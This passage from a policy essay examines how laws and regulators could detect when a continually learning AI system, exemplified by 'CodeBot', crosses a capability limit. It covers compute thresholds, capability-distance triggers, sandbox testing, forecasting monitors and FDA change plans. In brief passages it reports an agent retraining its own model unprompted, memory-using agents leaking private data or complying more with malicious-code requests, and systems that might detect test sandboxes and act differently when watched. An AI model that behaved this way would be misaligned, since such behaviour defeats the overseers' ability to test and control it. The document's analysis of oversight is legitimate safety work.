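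Companies that sign the code must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being as safe as one already assessed. Six months could be too long for a ban. In the earlier example, CodeBot started five points below the limit and gained one a month, so it would have crossed the limit before its first six-monthly report was due. A system that is *h* points below the limit and gains at most *v* points a month needs another test within *h*/*v* months, so the regulator can set a safe fixed interval only if it has a rough estimate of *v*.

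### Reports before release in American law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, but they do not require a regulator to decide whether a modified system may keep running. The report describes the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three states' laws with a draft federal bill and finds their main duties very similar.

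SB 53 is vague about which changes count as a substantial modification. Its definitions, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, cover "frontier model" and "deploy" but not that term. New York could be more precise, since the RAISE Act lets the state write detailed rules.

The word "deploy" is also hard to apply to CodeBot. Under California law, it means making a model available to a third party. When a company releases a new checkpoint, this happens at an identifiable moment, but CodeBot's users already have access when its weights change. A prosecutor could argue that every update makes a slightly different model available and is therefore a new deployment. The developer could reply that it deployed CodeBot once and has taken no action since.

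#### The FRONTIER Act's definition

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model's weights and adding a new feature. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

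Suppose that CodeBot is large enough for the bill to apply, and that its developer releases it with learning switched off, then switches learning on in March. This probably enables a new fine-tuning capability, so the developer has to publish a report. By June, CodeBot has learned a great deal from its users, which has changed the model. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover this change, because the developer still deploys CodeBot the same way it did in March.

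The bill's definition of a frontier model supports the opposite reading. It counts the computation used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" when determining whether a model is large enough. The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves substantial modifications, in which case CodeBot undergoes one whenever it learns. The correct reading matters to developers because the penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Six months of unreported learning could cost about $180 million.

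The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decide what counts as a substantial modification, with 180 days to issue criteria. Those criteria should state whether learning counts, including when a system learns from the day of its release. The developer of such a system never switches on a new capability, so under the literal reading it could file one report and never have to file another. Stored memory raises the same problem. Adding a memory feature to an existing product may be a substantial modification, but what the system later writes in its memory doesn't change how the developer deploys it.

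The July text has other provisions that could apply to a system whose learning went wrong. Licensed outside organisations would report at least every six months on how well the very largest developers manage catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, even if it harmed nobody. In California, such a modification is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. If an agent running on a frontier model retrained that model without being told to, as Irregular observed in an open-weights system, the developer might have to report it under the July text but not under California's rules.

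#### The revised bill and the MONITOR Act

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three leading federal proposals. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would let the government block dangerous models. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. A developer would therefore have to follow state triggers such as California's as well as any federal one.

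According to Cappelletti, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the Sanders-Casar bill would require it before deployment. The effect on a learning system depends on what the approval covers. If it covers a product, CodeBot needs approval once and can then learn for years. If it covers an exact set of weights, a company that released a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer, would need about 1,750 approvals a year. A workable licence would have to specify how much a system may differ from the approved version before the approval lapses, and a regulator would need a way to measure the difference.

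### Counting the computation used for learning

The simplest measure is the computation used in training. California, New York and the July FRONTIER Act all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. California and the FRONTIER Act explicitly count computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications by the developer. A model could therefore start below the threshold and become a frontier model by learning from its users.

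An illustrative example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ of its weights for each token it processes (its active parameters) and trains on 10¹² tokens of user activity a day. Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests would add up to that many tokens if each contained 2,500. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. The total is

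6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations a day.

If the original training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model passes the threshold after

(10²⁶ − 5 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 10²³) ≈ 83 days.

The result depends heavily on how much of the activity the model learns from. If the developer trained it on only one token in a hundred, the model would take about 23 years to pass the threshold.

The model becomes a frontier model only after 83 days on sale, so a duty to publish a report by the time of deployment arises after the deadline has passed. SB 53 may avoid this problem, because its definition of a frontier developer includes somebody who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to make it a frontier model. A company that always planned to train its model on three months of user activity might therefore have duties from the start.

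Continued learning would meet the EU's one-third test sooner. A company that applied the same learning to another company's model would use a third of the original 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 28 days, assuming that regulators add the days together. If it didn't know how much computation the original training used, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ operations, which it would reach in less than six days. But few companies have that much user activity to learn from. A company with a thousandth as much would take 76 years, rather than 28 days, to reach the first threshold.

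#### Learning that the count misses

The count rises quickly only when many users teach the same model through ordinary training. The table shows how long other kinds of learning would take to add the same 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Kind of learning | Operations counted | Time to add 5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One model learns from all users | 6 × 10²³ a day | 83 days |
| A million copies each learn from one user | 6 × 10¹⁷ a day per copy | About 228,000 years |
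| A model edits its own weights once a day | At most 10¹⁹ a day | About 14,000 years |
| A system stores notes or programs | None | Never |

With a million copies, a regulator could add up all their computation and get 83 days again, but no single copy would have done that much learning. One copy might have learned something dangerous after a week, while the rest had learned only harmless details, such as which abbreviations their users prefer.

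Self-editing adds very little compute, even if a regulator counts the whole session in which the model works out and tests its edit. Sessions like those run by Fan and colleagues use roughly 10¹⁹ operations each, so it would take about five million of them to add 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator might not count these sessions at all, since they resemble ordinary use. If a user started the session, the developer would also have a good argument that it had not applied the modification.

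Stored memory adds no training, because the system writes and reads its notes without being trained. Yet Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code when it used stored strategies, and the largest gain that Asawa and colleagues measured came from experience kept in context.

The count is also a weak measure of ability when a model does learn through training. If algorithms improve as Scher and colleagues expect, the same amount of computation will produce a more capable model. California's definition of a frontier model excludes models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable they are.

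This suggests that the threshold should fall over time, but the July FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations may instead cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter warn that hundreds of models may exceed it within a few years, although they designed the rules for 5 to 15 companies. A computation threshold can be too low to single out the most capable models and, once algorithms improve, can still miss equally capable ones trained with less computation.

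Computation still has a practical advantage over tests of ability, because a developer can calculate it in advance and a model can't reduce the figure by performing badly on purpose. A ban could sensibly keep a compute trigger for large training runs after release, as long as nobody assumes a low count means a system hasn't changed.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

A regulator could instead compare what the system did at approval with what it does now. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They think the decision to count a modified model as new under the AI Act should not depend on whether the provider retrained it or it learned in use.

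Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators grade tasks by difficulty and estimate the level of difficulty a model can handle in each of four broad cognitive domains. Let *C*ᵢ be the level in domain *i* for the original model and *C*′ᵢ the level for the altered one. The distance between the two profiles is

*d*₁ = Σᵢ |*C*′ᵢ − *C*ᵢ|,

the total of the changes, ignoring whether each is up or down. If a model improves by 0.3 in one domain, declines by 0.1 in another and stays the same in the other two, the distance is 0.4. Evaluators could also use the largest single change,

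*d*∞ = maxᵢ |*C*′ᵢ − *C*ᵢ|,

which is 0.3 in this case. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because it takes account of every domain and because successive changes add up. If a model improves by 0.2 in one domain in March and by 0.2 in another in April, *d*₁ from the original is 0.4, while *d*∞ is still only 0.2.

#### Comparing individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still answer individual questions differently. The study therefore also considers Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, a score that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It measures how often two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

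For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *A*. Let *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has *k* options, two independent models with those averages would have an expected agreement of

*E* = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂)/(*k* − 1).

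The score is then

κ = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*).

The score is 1 when the models agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as independent models would. Suppose CodeBot gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right both at approval and six months later, and gives the same answer on 90 of them. If the evaluators count only its chosen answers, the observed agreement *A* is 0.90 and the expected agreement *E* is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The score is about 0.71, which shows that some of CodeBot's answers have changed although its accuracy has not.

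CAPA could help detect that a system has changed, but it would be a poor trigger for a ban. As Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a model might give the same answers as before to all but the hardest questions and improve sharply on those. If the test contained few such questions, CAPA would barely move, while the capability profile would show a large gain, of the kind a superintelligence ban is mainly meant to address. Pacchiardi and colleagues also favour profiles because they think a general-purpose model should count as new when its behaviour changes across many tasks, not just a few.

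#### Memory and the cost of testing

The study covers models, not the systems built from them. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat stored memory as a change in what the model reads rather than in the model itself, though they accept that it may change the AI *system*. That is reasonable for deciding when a model is new. Under a ban, however, an evaluator could test a model without its stored memory and find a distance of zero between the old and new versions, even if that memory took the system over the limit. The evaluator should test both versions with whatever memory they have in use.

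Using capability profiles as a trigger is also somewhat circular. The trigger is meant to determine when a regulator should test a system again, but the regulator needs a new profile to calculate the distance. If that profile is good enough, the regulator can compare it directly with the capability limit and doesn't need the distance.

A trigger for reassessment is useful only if checking it takes less work than the assessment itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running experiments to find indicators that are easier to measure. Researchers would apply a common method, such as fine-tuning, to several models while varying the amount of data or computation. They would then measure the change in each model's profile and check whether any of the easier indicators predicts it. But removing skills from a model is much easier than adding new ones, so the same amount of training could produce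 a large loss or a small gain.

The study sets no threshold for either measure, because the authors consider that a choice for policymakers.

### Small steps and the choice of baseline

Even a good measure can fail if the regulator compares the system with the wrong version. Suppose a licence requires new approval when the distance reaches 0.5, and CodeBot improves by 0.05 a week, always in the same direction. If the developer compares each week's version with last week's, it finds a distance of 0.05 every time and never needs approval. After a year, CodeBot has moved 2.6 from the approved version, more than five times the permitted distance.

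If the developer compares each version with the approved one, the distance after *w* weeks is 0.05*w*, and CodeBot reaches the threshold in week 10. This comparison also works better when tests are imprecise. A test with an error of 0.1 can't reliably detect a change of 0.05 from one week to the next, but it can detect a change of 0.5 since approval.

The calculation assumes steady improvement. If CodeBot were equally likely to gain or lose 0.05 each week in a single domain, its typical distance from the approved version after *w* weeks would be 0.05√*w*, which reaches 0.5 after about 100 weeks. Most learning after release falls between these two cases, because developers reward improvement but new experience can undo earlier gains.

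The baseline should move only when a regulator approves a later version. Otherwise a developer could file a routine report every nine weeks, call the latest version its new baseline and never reach the threshold. The EU's definition of substantial modification is well structured for this purpose because it refers back to an assessment rather than to the previous update. The American reporting laws have no fixed baseline for a model that changes gradually.

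A limit on the speed of improvement has the same weakness as a comparison with last week's version. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let a federal agency require companies to specify and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow. A limit of 0.1 a week would allow CodeBot to gain 0.05 a week indefinitely. A speed limit would give a regulator time to respond, but the law would still need a limit on the total.

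### Why a ban needs a one-sided trigger

A distance measure counts losses of ability the same as gains. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, since one that has forgotten half of what it knew may well need new documentation. But a ban prohibits systems that are too capable, so a decline in ability should not normally require new approval. Learning systems often forget, and if losses also triggered a review, a regulator could spend much of its time on systems that had moved further below the limit.

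A more serious problem is that a system can cross the limit without moving very far. Suppose a ban applies to any system that exceeds level 5 in at least three of the four domains, as a rough version of the "most cognitive tasks" definition. A regulator approves a system with levels of 5.2, 5.1, 4.7 and 3.0, since only two of them exceed 5. Learning then raises the third figure to 5.1. The system is now illegal, but it has moved only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 threshold for new approval. If the fourth figure had fallen from 3.0 to 2.4 instead, the distance would have been 0.6, and the developer would have needed approval for a system that was no closer to breaking the ban.

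The definition of superintelligence also affects which gains matter. If the ban covered only systems above level 5 in all four domains, as a rough version of "essentially all cognitive tasks", the rise from 4.7 to 5.1 would not be enough to trigger it. The regulator would have to watch the weakest domain most closely, since the system would remain legal while its level there was 5 or below. Further gains in the first two domains would increase the distance but not bring the system nearer to the limit under either definition.

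The trigger should therefore depend on how close the approved version was to the limit. In the three-domain example, the system had only 0.3 to spare, so a regulator might require a full assessment once a cheaper test showed a gain of 0.15 in the third domain. A system two levels below the limit in every domain could change much more before it needed another full assessment. A developer that wanted its product to learn freely would then have a reason to release it well below the limit.

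## Testing what a system could become

A trigger for new approval applies only after a system has changed. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also look ahead, by letting copies of a system learn before its release and measuring what they become. Since nobody can fully test a system that keeps learning after every update, evaluators would study its trajectory, the sequence of states an instance passes through as it learns.

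Evaluators would map the capabilities and propensities a system could develop and how likely each is. They would also forecast how a particular instance will change. The map is more useful against accidents, because it shows how often ordinary use produces harmful ones. Forecasting is more useful against an attacker who deliberately steers a system, because an unusual sequence of inputs may reveal the attempt.

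### Letting copies learn in a sandbox

A trajectory sandbox is a controlled environment in which many copies of a system work through long series of sessions. Evaluators could script what some copies of CodeBot experience, for example 200 sessions of security work followed by 100 of web design, then repeat the script with one condition changed. Other copies would work with simulated programmers who react to CodeBot's suggestions as real users might. A third group would choose their own next task, as agents often do. The feedback the copies learn from could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection.

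At regular intervals, evaluators pause each copy's learning, so that it can't learn from the test, and measure its capability and propensity. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that one score at the end of a long run is weak evidence because it doesn't show when an ability appeared, or whether it vanished and came back. Evaluators should test the same ability before the relevant experience, just afterwards and again after later updates, and compare the copy with a matched one whose memory they reset. The results fill a matrix in which *R*ₜ,ᵢ is the score on ability *i* after update *t*. For a ban, the highest score matters more than the last, because a system that exceeded the limit broke the ban even if it later forgot what it had learned.

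Simulated users are a weak point in these tests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that trust or distress in simulated users does not establish that real people would respond the same way. This objection applies less directly to a capability limit, which concerns the system rather than its users. But a language model playing a chemist may know less than a real chemist, and the copy being tested would then learn less than it would in real use. The system might also detect the sandbox and explore differently while evaluators are watching.

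#### An experiment with office assistants

Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing in such a sandbox in *Remembering More, Risking More*, a study of office assistants with stored memory. They replayed about 4,000 messages to the assistant of a simulated medical practice and did the same for a university registrar. After every 200 messages, they gave the assistant the same 40 requests and kept this test out of its memory.

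They also ran each request with no memory at all. A failure counted against memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something stored. One patient with diabetes might ask about medication, for instance, and receive details from another patient's records. Let *U*(*x*, *ℓ*) be 1 for such a failure on request *x* after *ℓ* messages, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

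*q*(*ℓ*) = (1/40) Σₓ *U*(*x*, *ℓ*).

The comparison with assistants that had no memory was essential. When the researchers replayed a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations increased for assistants with and without memory, because the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive.

When the requests stayed the same, the failure rate usually rose as the system accumulated memories. In the simulated offices, it reached 30% to 50% for methods that search widely through old memories, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a method that keeps only recent ones. These figures overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers picked requests that had caused failures in a pilot. For randomly chosen requests, the failure rate was lower but also rose as memories accumulated.

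This experiment covers only scripted experience, since the assistant's replies did not affect the messages that came next. It also measures leaks rather than ability, but evaluators could replace the 40 requests with a capability test and keep the rest of the procedure.

### Forecasting where an instance is heading

A monitor would then be trained on the sandbox records. Each training example contains a copy's state, the experience that followed, and the capabilities and propensities that evaluators later measured. The monitor would estimate the probability that a customer's instance crosses the capability limit, given the instance's current state and its likely work over the next 20 sessions. It should also report its uncertainty and raise a warning when an instance becomes hard to predict.

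As an example of such forecasting, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed a model with 8 billion weights up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability *p* that it would answer the next question in character. With *N* samples in the context, their formula is

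log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*),

where *b* reflects the model's initial reluctance, and *γ* and *α* determine how quickly the samples add up as evidence. The probability stays low for a while and then rises suddenly, and the formula predicts where the rise comes. Its predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

That figure is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it sounds. The researchers also pushed the model towards or away from the persona by altering its internal activations, and the held-out data came from strengths of push they had not used to fit the formula. They did not fit it to short contexts and then predict long ones. The result shows that a simple formula can estimate what happens between tested conditions, but a regulator needs to know what happens beyond them.

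In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that predicts violations, but only within one task. It assigns an agent one of five risk levels based on the data the agent has read, the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible. They used 285 simulated runs to estimate a matrix *P* of the probabilities of moving between levels. The chance that an agent at level *i* commits a violation within *h* steps is the corresponding entry of *P*ʰ. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs.

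Much of the monitor's success may come from identifying the type of task. Across all 357 runs, agents committed violations in every communication task and in 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of debugging and system administration tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, and no others, would have caught 97% of violations with 12% false alarms, about the same as the monitor. The monitor also estimates when a violation will come, but its accuracy might fall sharply on a more even mix of tasks.

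*PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes that shortcut harder by pairing each record of an agent preparing something unethical with an innocent record of the same task. The monitor is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one. People scored 0.907 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, after the researchers excluded those who did very badly. The open model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839. The best of three specialised safety filters scored 0.261, well below the 0.667 that calling every record unethical would have earned. These filters look for explicit harm, so they rarely flagged anything.

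Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks what an assistant has retrieved from memory before it replies. It caught 97.0% of the memory-related failures in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office, but its F1 scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. *DriftGuard* (2026) tries to identify which memory caused a failure. It creates training data by branching a run at each action and changing one retrieved memory to find which one altered the outcome.

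None of these monitors forecasts a lasting gain in ability. They predict a reply, a violation a few steps ahead, or the effect of examples within a single context. CodeBot's regulator would want to know what CodeBot could do in month six.

### Estimating the maximum directly

A simpler approach is to make the system as capable as possible before release and then test it. Evaluators could fine-tune it on relevant material, remove its refusals, give it the best available tools and fill its memory with expert advice. They would take its highest score as an estimate of what it could become. Developers already do some of this, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that mapping trajectories still adds something, because current practice ignores information about how a particular system will be used.

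For a capability limit, the direct method avoids the need to simulate ordinary users. It also suits a ban on potential with a fixed budget, because the regulator can give a skilled team that budget and see whether the team can push the system over the limit.

The trouble is that this "maximum" is really a minimum. If the team brings the system from its initial state *z*₀ to states *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ within budget *k*, then

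max *C*(*z*ᵢ) ≤ max { *C*(*z*′) : *z*′ in *R*ₖ(*z*₀) },

because the team can find only what it tries. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap can be large. The persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues show that a team could stop just before a sudden change and conclude that nothing was happening. GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small Qwen model added 40 points in mathematics, and a team using ordinary fine-tuning might never have considered such an edit. Even a different agent program can be worth almost ten points, as *Continual Learning Exam* found.

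More effort does not guarantee a better estimate either. The memory benchmarks showed that elaborate memory software can leave a system's performance unchanged or even worsen it, so a team that relied on such software could underestimate the system. None of these studies compared an estimate made before release with what users later achieved, which is the evidence a regulator would most want.

A safety margin helps if it is wide enough. Suppose the team raises a system's score from 40 to 52 and the limit is 65. The remaining 13 points would cover a better agent program, but not another improvement on the scale of the Qwen repair. A regulator could reasonably use the direct estimate first and save the expensive sandbox for systems that come close to the limit.

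### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A forecast assumes that instances in nearly the same state, with nearly the same experience, will end up with nearly the same abilities. Chaotic systems violate this assumption. In such a system, a small initial difference *δ* grows after *t* sessions to about

*δ*e^(*λt*),

where *λ*, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches *Δ*, it works for about

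*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

sessions. With *λ* = 0.1 per session, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerable error of 0.1, the horizon is 10 × ln 100, or about 46 sessions. Somebody who opens the assistant five times a day would get there in nine days.

Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely extends the horizon by only about 23 sessions (10 × ln 10), and another tenfold improvement adds the same again. Halving *λ* would double the original horizon to 92 sessions, so making the system less sensitive is likely to help more than measuring it more precisely. Randomness in the system's answers does not remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

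The values in this example are illustrative, and the available experiments cover only single answers or conversations. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that encode a prompt for a model with 1.5 billion weights. At first, the original and altered runs usually produced the same text, and the hidden difference between them sometimes shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, they diverged quickly. Because the differences grew in jumps, exponential curves fitted them poorly, and the researchers preferred to count the tokens before the first visible difference. If learning across sessions behaves the same way, the formula for *T* could be badly misleading, since two instances might look identical until just before they diverge.

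Groups of agents can also be sensitive to small changes. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) describes committees of five agents that deliberated for 20 rounds. Exact reruns gave identical results, but rewording the scenario without changing its meaning could change the final decision. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) finds that a model's output space breaks up into hundreds of chaotic regions near the boundary between two outputs.

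Different words do not necessarily mean different abilities, though. A meteorologist who can't say whether it will rain on 3 May can still say that July will be warmer than January. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the messages their assistants received, failure rates for most memory methods still rose as more was stored. The content of the experience mattered more than its exact order, which should make forecasting easier. The main exception was a memory organised as a tree, whose failure rate dropped substantially when the order was fully random. The refund in the simulation by Shao and colleagues suggests that a single event may matter too.

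*Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a small test with forecasts fixed in advance. Pairs of identical agents went through different simulated experiences for 40 turns. As predicted, the difference between them grew steadily and then levelled off, but it was only 1.87 times the background level, compared with a forecast of 3.25. The main comparison used only ten pairs, so the evidence is slim, but it suggests that the general course of learning may be easier to predict than its size.

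### End states that no run reaches

A system may also have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Trajectories that start in the region around an attractor, called its basin, move toward it. In a Hopfield network, an early type of neural network that stores patterns, each stored pattern is an attractor, and a run that starts near one pattern gives no information about the others.

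One reason learning systems could have attractors is that an agent's stored notes influence what it does, and therefore which notes it writes next. An instance that happens to write a few reusable tools in its first week might keep building on them, while thousands of others never start. If no sandbox copy happens to write such tools early on, evaluators will see only the ordinary end state, however long they let the copies run. Users can also make a system less likely to leave an attractor by rewarding the behaviour typical of it.

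Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something similar in 20-turn debates. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies moved towards a region of style and content characteristic of that model. Selected debates ended in comparable regions when they were repeated with three random seeds. When different models debated, they shifted each other away from their usual regions. Claude Haiku shifted its partners strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to shift.

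These experiments show one typical region per model and don't demonstrate a hidden second one. They also measure how models talk rather than what they can do. Even so, evaluators who had watched GPT-4.1 nano talk only to itself would have had a consistent but misleading picture of where it ends up with other conversation partners, so a sandbox needs many kinds of simulated user.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

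One run can prove that a system is dangerous. If a copy crosses the limit in the sandbox and a repeat test rules out a measurement error, the system can cross the limit, however many other runs are harmless. Proving that a system cannot cross the limit would require covering every state it could reach and every experience it could have, and a finite set of runs covers only some of them. A harmless run also doesn't show that similar starting points are harmless, because the boundaries between the basins of different attractors can be so intricate that a harmless starting point lies right beside a dangerous one.

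Evaluators can still limit the *probability* of a crossing. Suppose each run independently has a probability *p* of crossing. The chance of seeing no crossing in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the crossing rate is about 0.1%. For a product with 10 million instances, this still allows up to 10,000 expected crossings. The true number could be zero, but evaluators can't establish that from these runs. They would need 30 million clean runs, three times the number of instances, to lower the bound to one expected crossing.

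Even the 0.1% figure holds only if the sandbox resembles real use. If 1% of customers do a kind of work that nobody simulated, the runs provide no evidence about those 100,000 instances. They also provide no evidence about session 301 if every run ended at session 300. If one language model plays all the users, the runs all omit behavior that model wouldn't produce, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent runs would. The calculation is nearly irrelevant when an attacker searches for the rare sequence of inputs that takes the system over the limit, because it estimates only how often ordinary users would stumble on that sequence.

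The copies' scores give a regulator more information than a count of how many crossed the limit. If the best of 3,000 copies peaked at 45 against a limit of 65, the regulator has more reason for confidence than if several reached 64. But this assumes that extreme results lie on a continuous curve with ordinary ones, which might not be true if the system has a hidden attractor.

### Designing systems that are easier to predict

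Pacchiardi and colleagues do not think these obstacles defeat their proposal. How often chaos and hidden attractors occur in a given system is an empirical question, and evaluators can start answering it by testing today's agents that have memory. Some critics doubt that anyone can build a general-purpose learning system without these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody can tell before trying. They also want developers to use the test results to choose learning methods that are easier to evaluate.

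Their most precise suggestion is a contractive update rule, which brings different states closer together whenever they receive the same experience. If *d* is the distance between two states, the rule satisfies

*d*(*U*(*z*, *x*), *U*(*z*′, *x*)) ≤ *ρ* *d*(*z*, *z*′), with *ρ* < 1,

where *U* now stands for a whole session's update and *x* for the session's experience, including feedback. With *ρ* = 0.9, an initial difference shrinks to 1% of its size in 44 sessions. Small measurement errors therefore fade instead of growing, and two instances with the same experience cannot settle into different end states. Instances with different experience can still move apart, but only so far. If one session's difference in experience separates them by at most *ε*, the distance between instances that started out identical never exceeds *ε*/(1 − *ρ*), which is 10*ε* here. That is a guarantee about all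 possible runs, which no sandbox can give.

A rule that shrinks every difference between instances also makes the system forget what it learns. A lesson creates a difference between an instance that has had it and one that has not, so the contraction reduces the lesson's effect too, to 1% of its original size after 44 sessions. The short-memory assistants tested by Al-Tawaha and colleagues may reflect the same trade-off, since they stayed comparatively safe by not drawing on old experience. A developer could limit the contraction to some parts of the system, but would then lose the guarantee for the rest.

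Choosing goals for a system that directs its own learning involves a different trade-off. Curiosity leads the system into states that evaluators might otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. A drive to avoid surprise makes it steadier, but could trap it in an attractor. Developers could also stop an instance from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts become unreliable, about 46 sessions in the earlier example, or have it pause or undo its learning when the monitor can no longer track it.

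All of these measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how a regulator might require them. A company that markets its assistant as having permanent memory has little commercial reason to adopt a rule that limits that memory.

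## Approving a range of learning in advance

A regulator can make limits on what a system learns binding by approving them together with the system. It approves a set *A* of states rather than a single state *z*₀, and the system stays legal as long as *z*ₜ remains in *A*. The developer describes *A* in a predetermined change plan, which specifies the changes the system may undergo without new approval.

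The main precedent comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This approach suits a hip implant better than software that improves with data, so in 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers include a plan for future changes in their first application. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, and manufacturers now need no new authorisation for changes that follow an approved plan.

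### What the FDA approves

The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts. The first is a description of modifications, which FDA official Guerrieri summed up in a talk, *FDA Perspective* (2025), as what the manufacturer intends the algorithm "to become as it learns".

Suppose a company that sells software for finding tumours on scans might want to retrain it on data from new patients and accept images from another make of scanner. The FDA wants the company's plan to list only a few specific changes that the company can test, and every change must keep the device within its intended use. The plan should also state how often the changes will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether all copies will change alike or each hospital's copy will adapt to its own patients. A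 plan can therefore cover continual learning in principle. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set guardrails for them.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will make and test each change. The company keeps its test data apart from its training data, sets the pass mark in advance, and compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a change fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. After a release, the company tells users what changed and monitors how the device performs.

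The third part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. For example, retraining on new patients and adding a scanner might each be harmless, but the retrained software might do worse on the new scanner's images.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new authorisation. A ban could copy this by making it an offence in itself to skip a test or release an update that failed one.

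Many manufacturers get FDA clearance for a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the comparison uses the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents updates that the agency has not reviewed from gradually shifting the standard for other products.

Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has already been through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the new version could not do worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. But Fibresolve is a locked device, meaning its algorithm stays fixed between updates, and its developers chose when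 to retrain it.

### Few plans, and mostly locked devices

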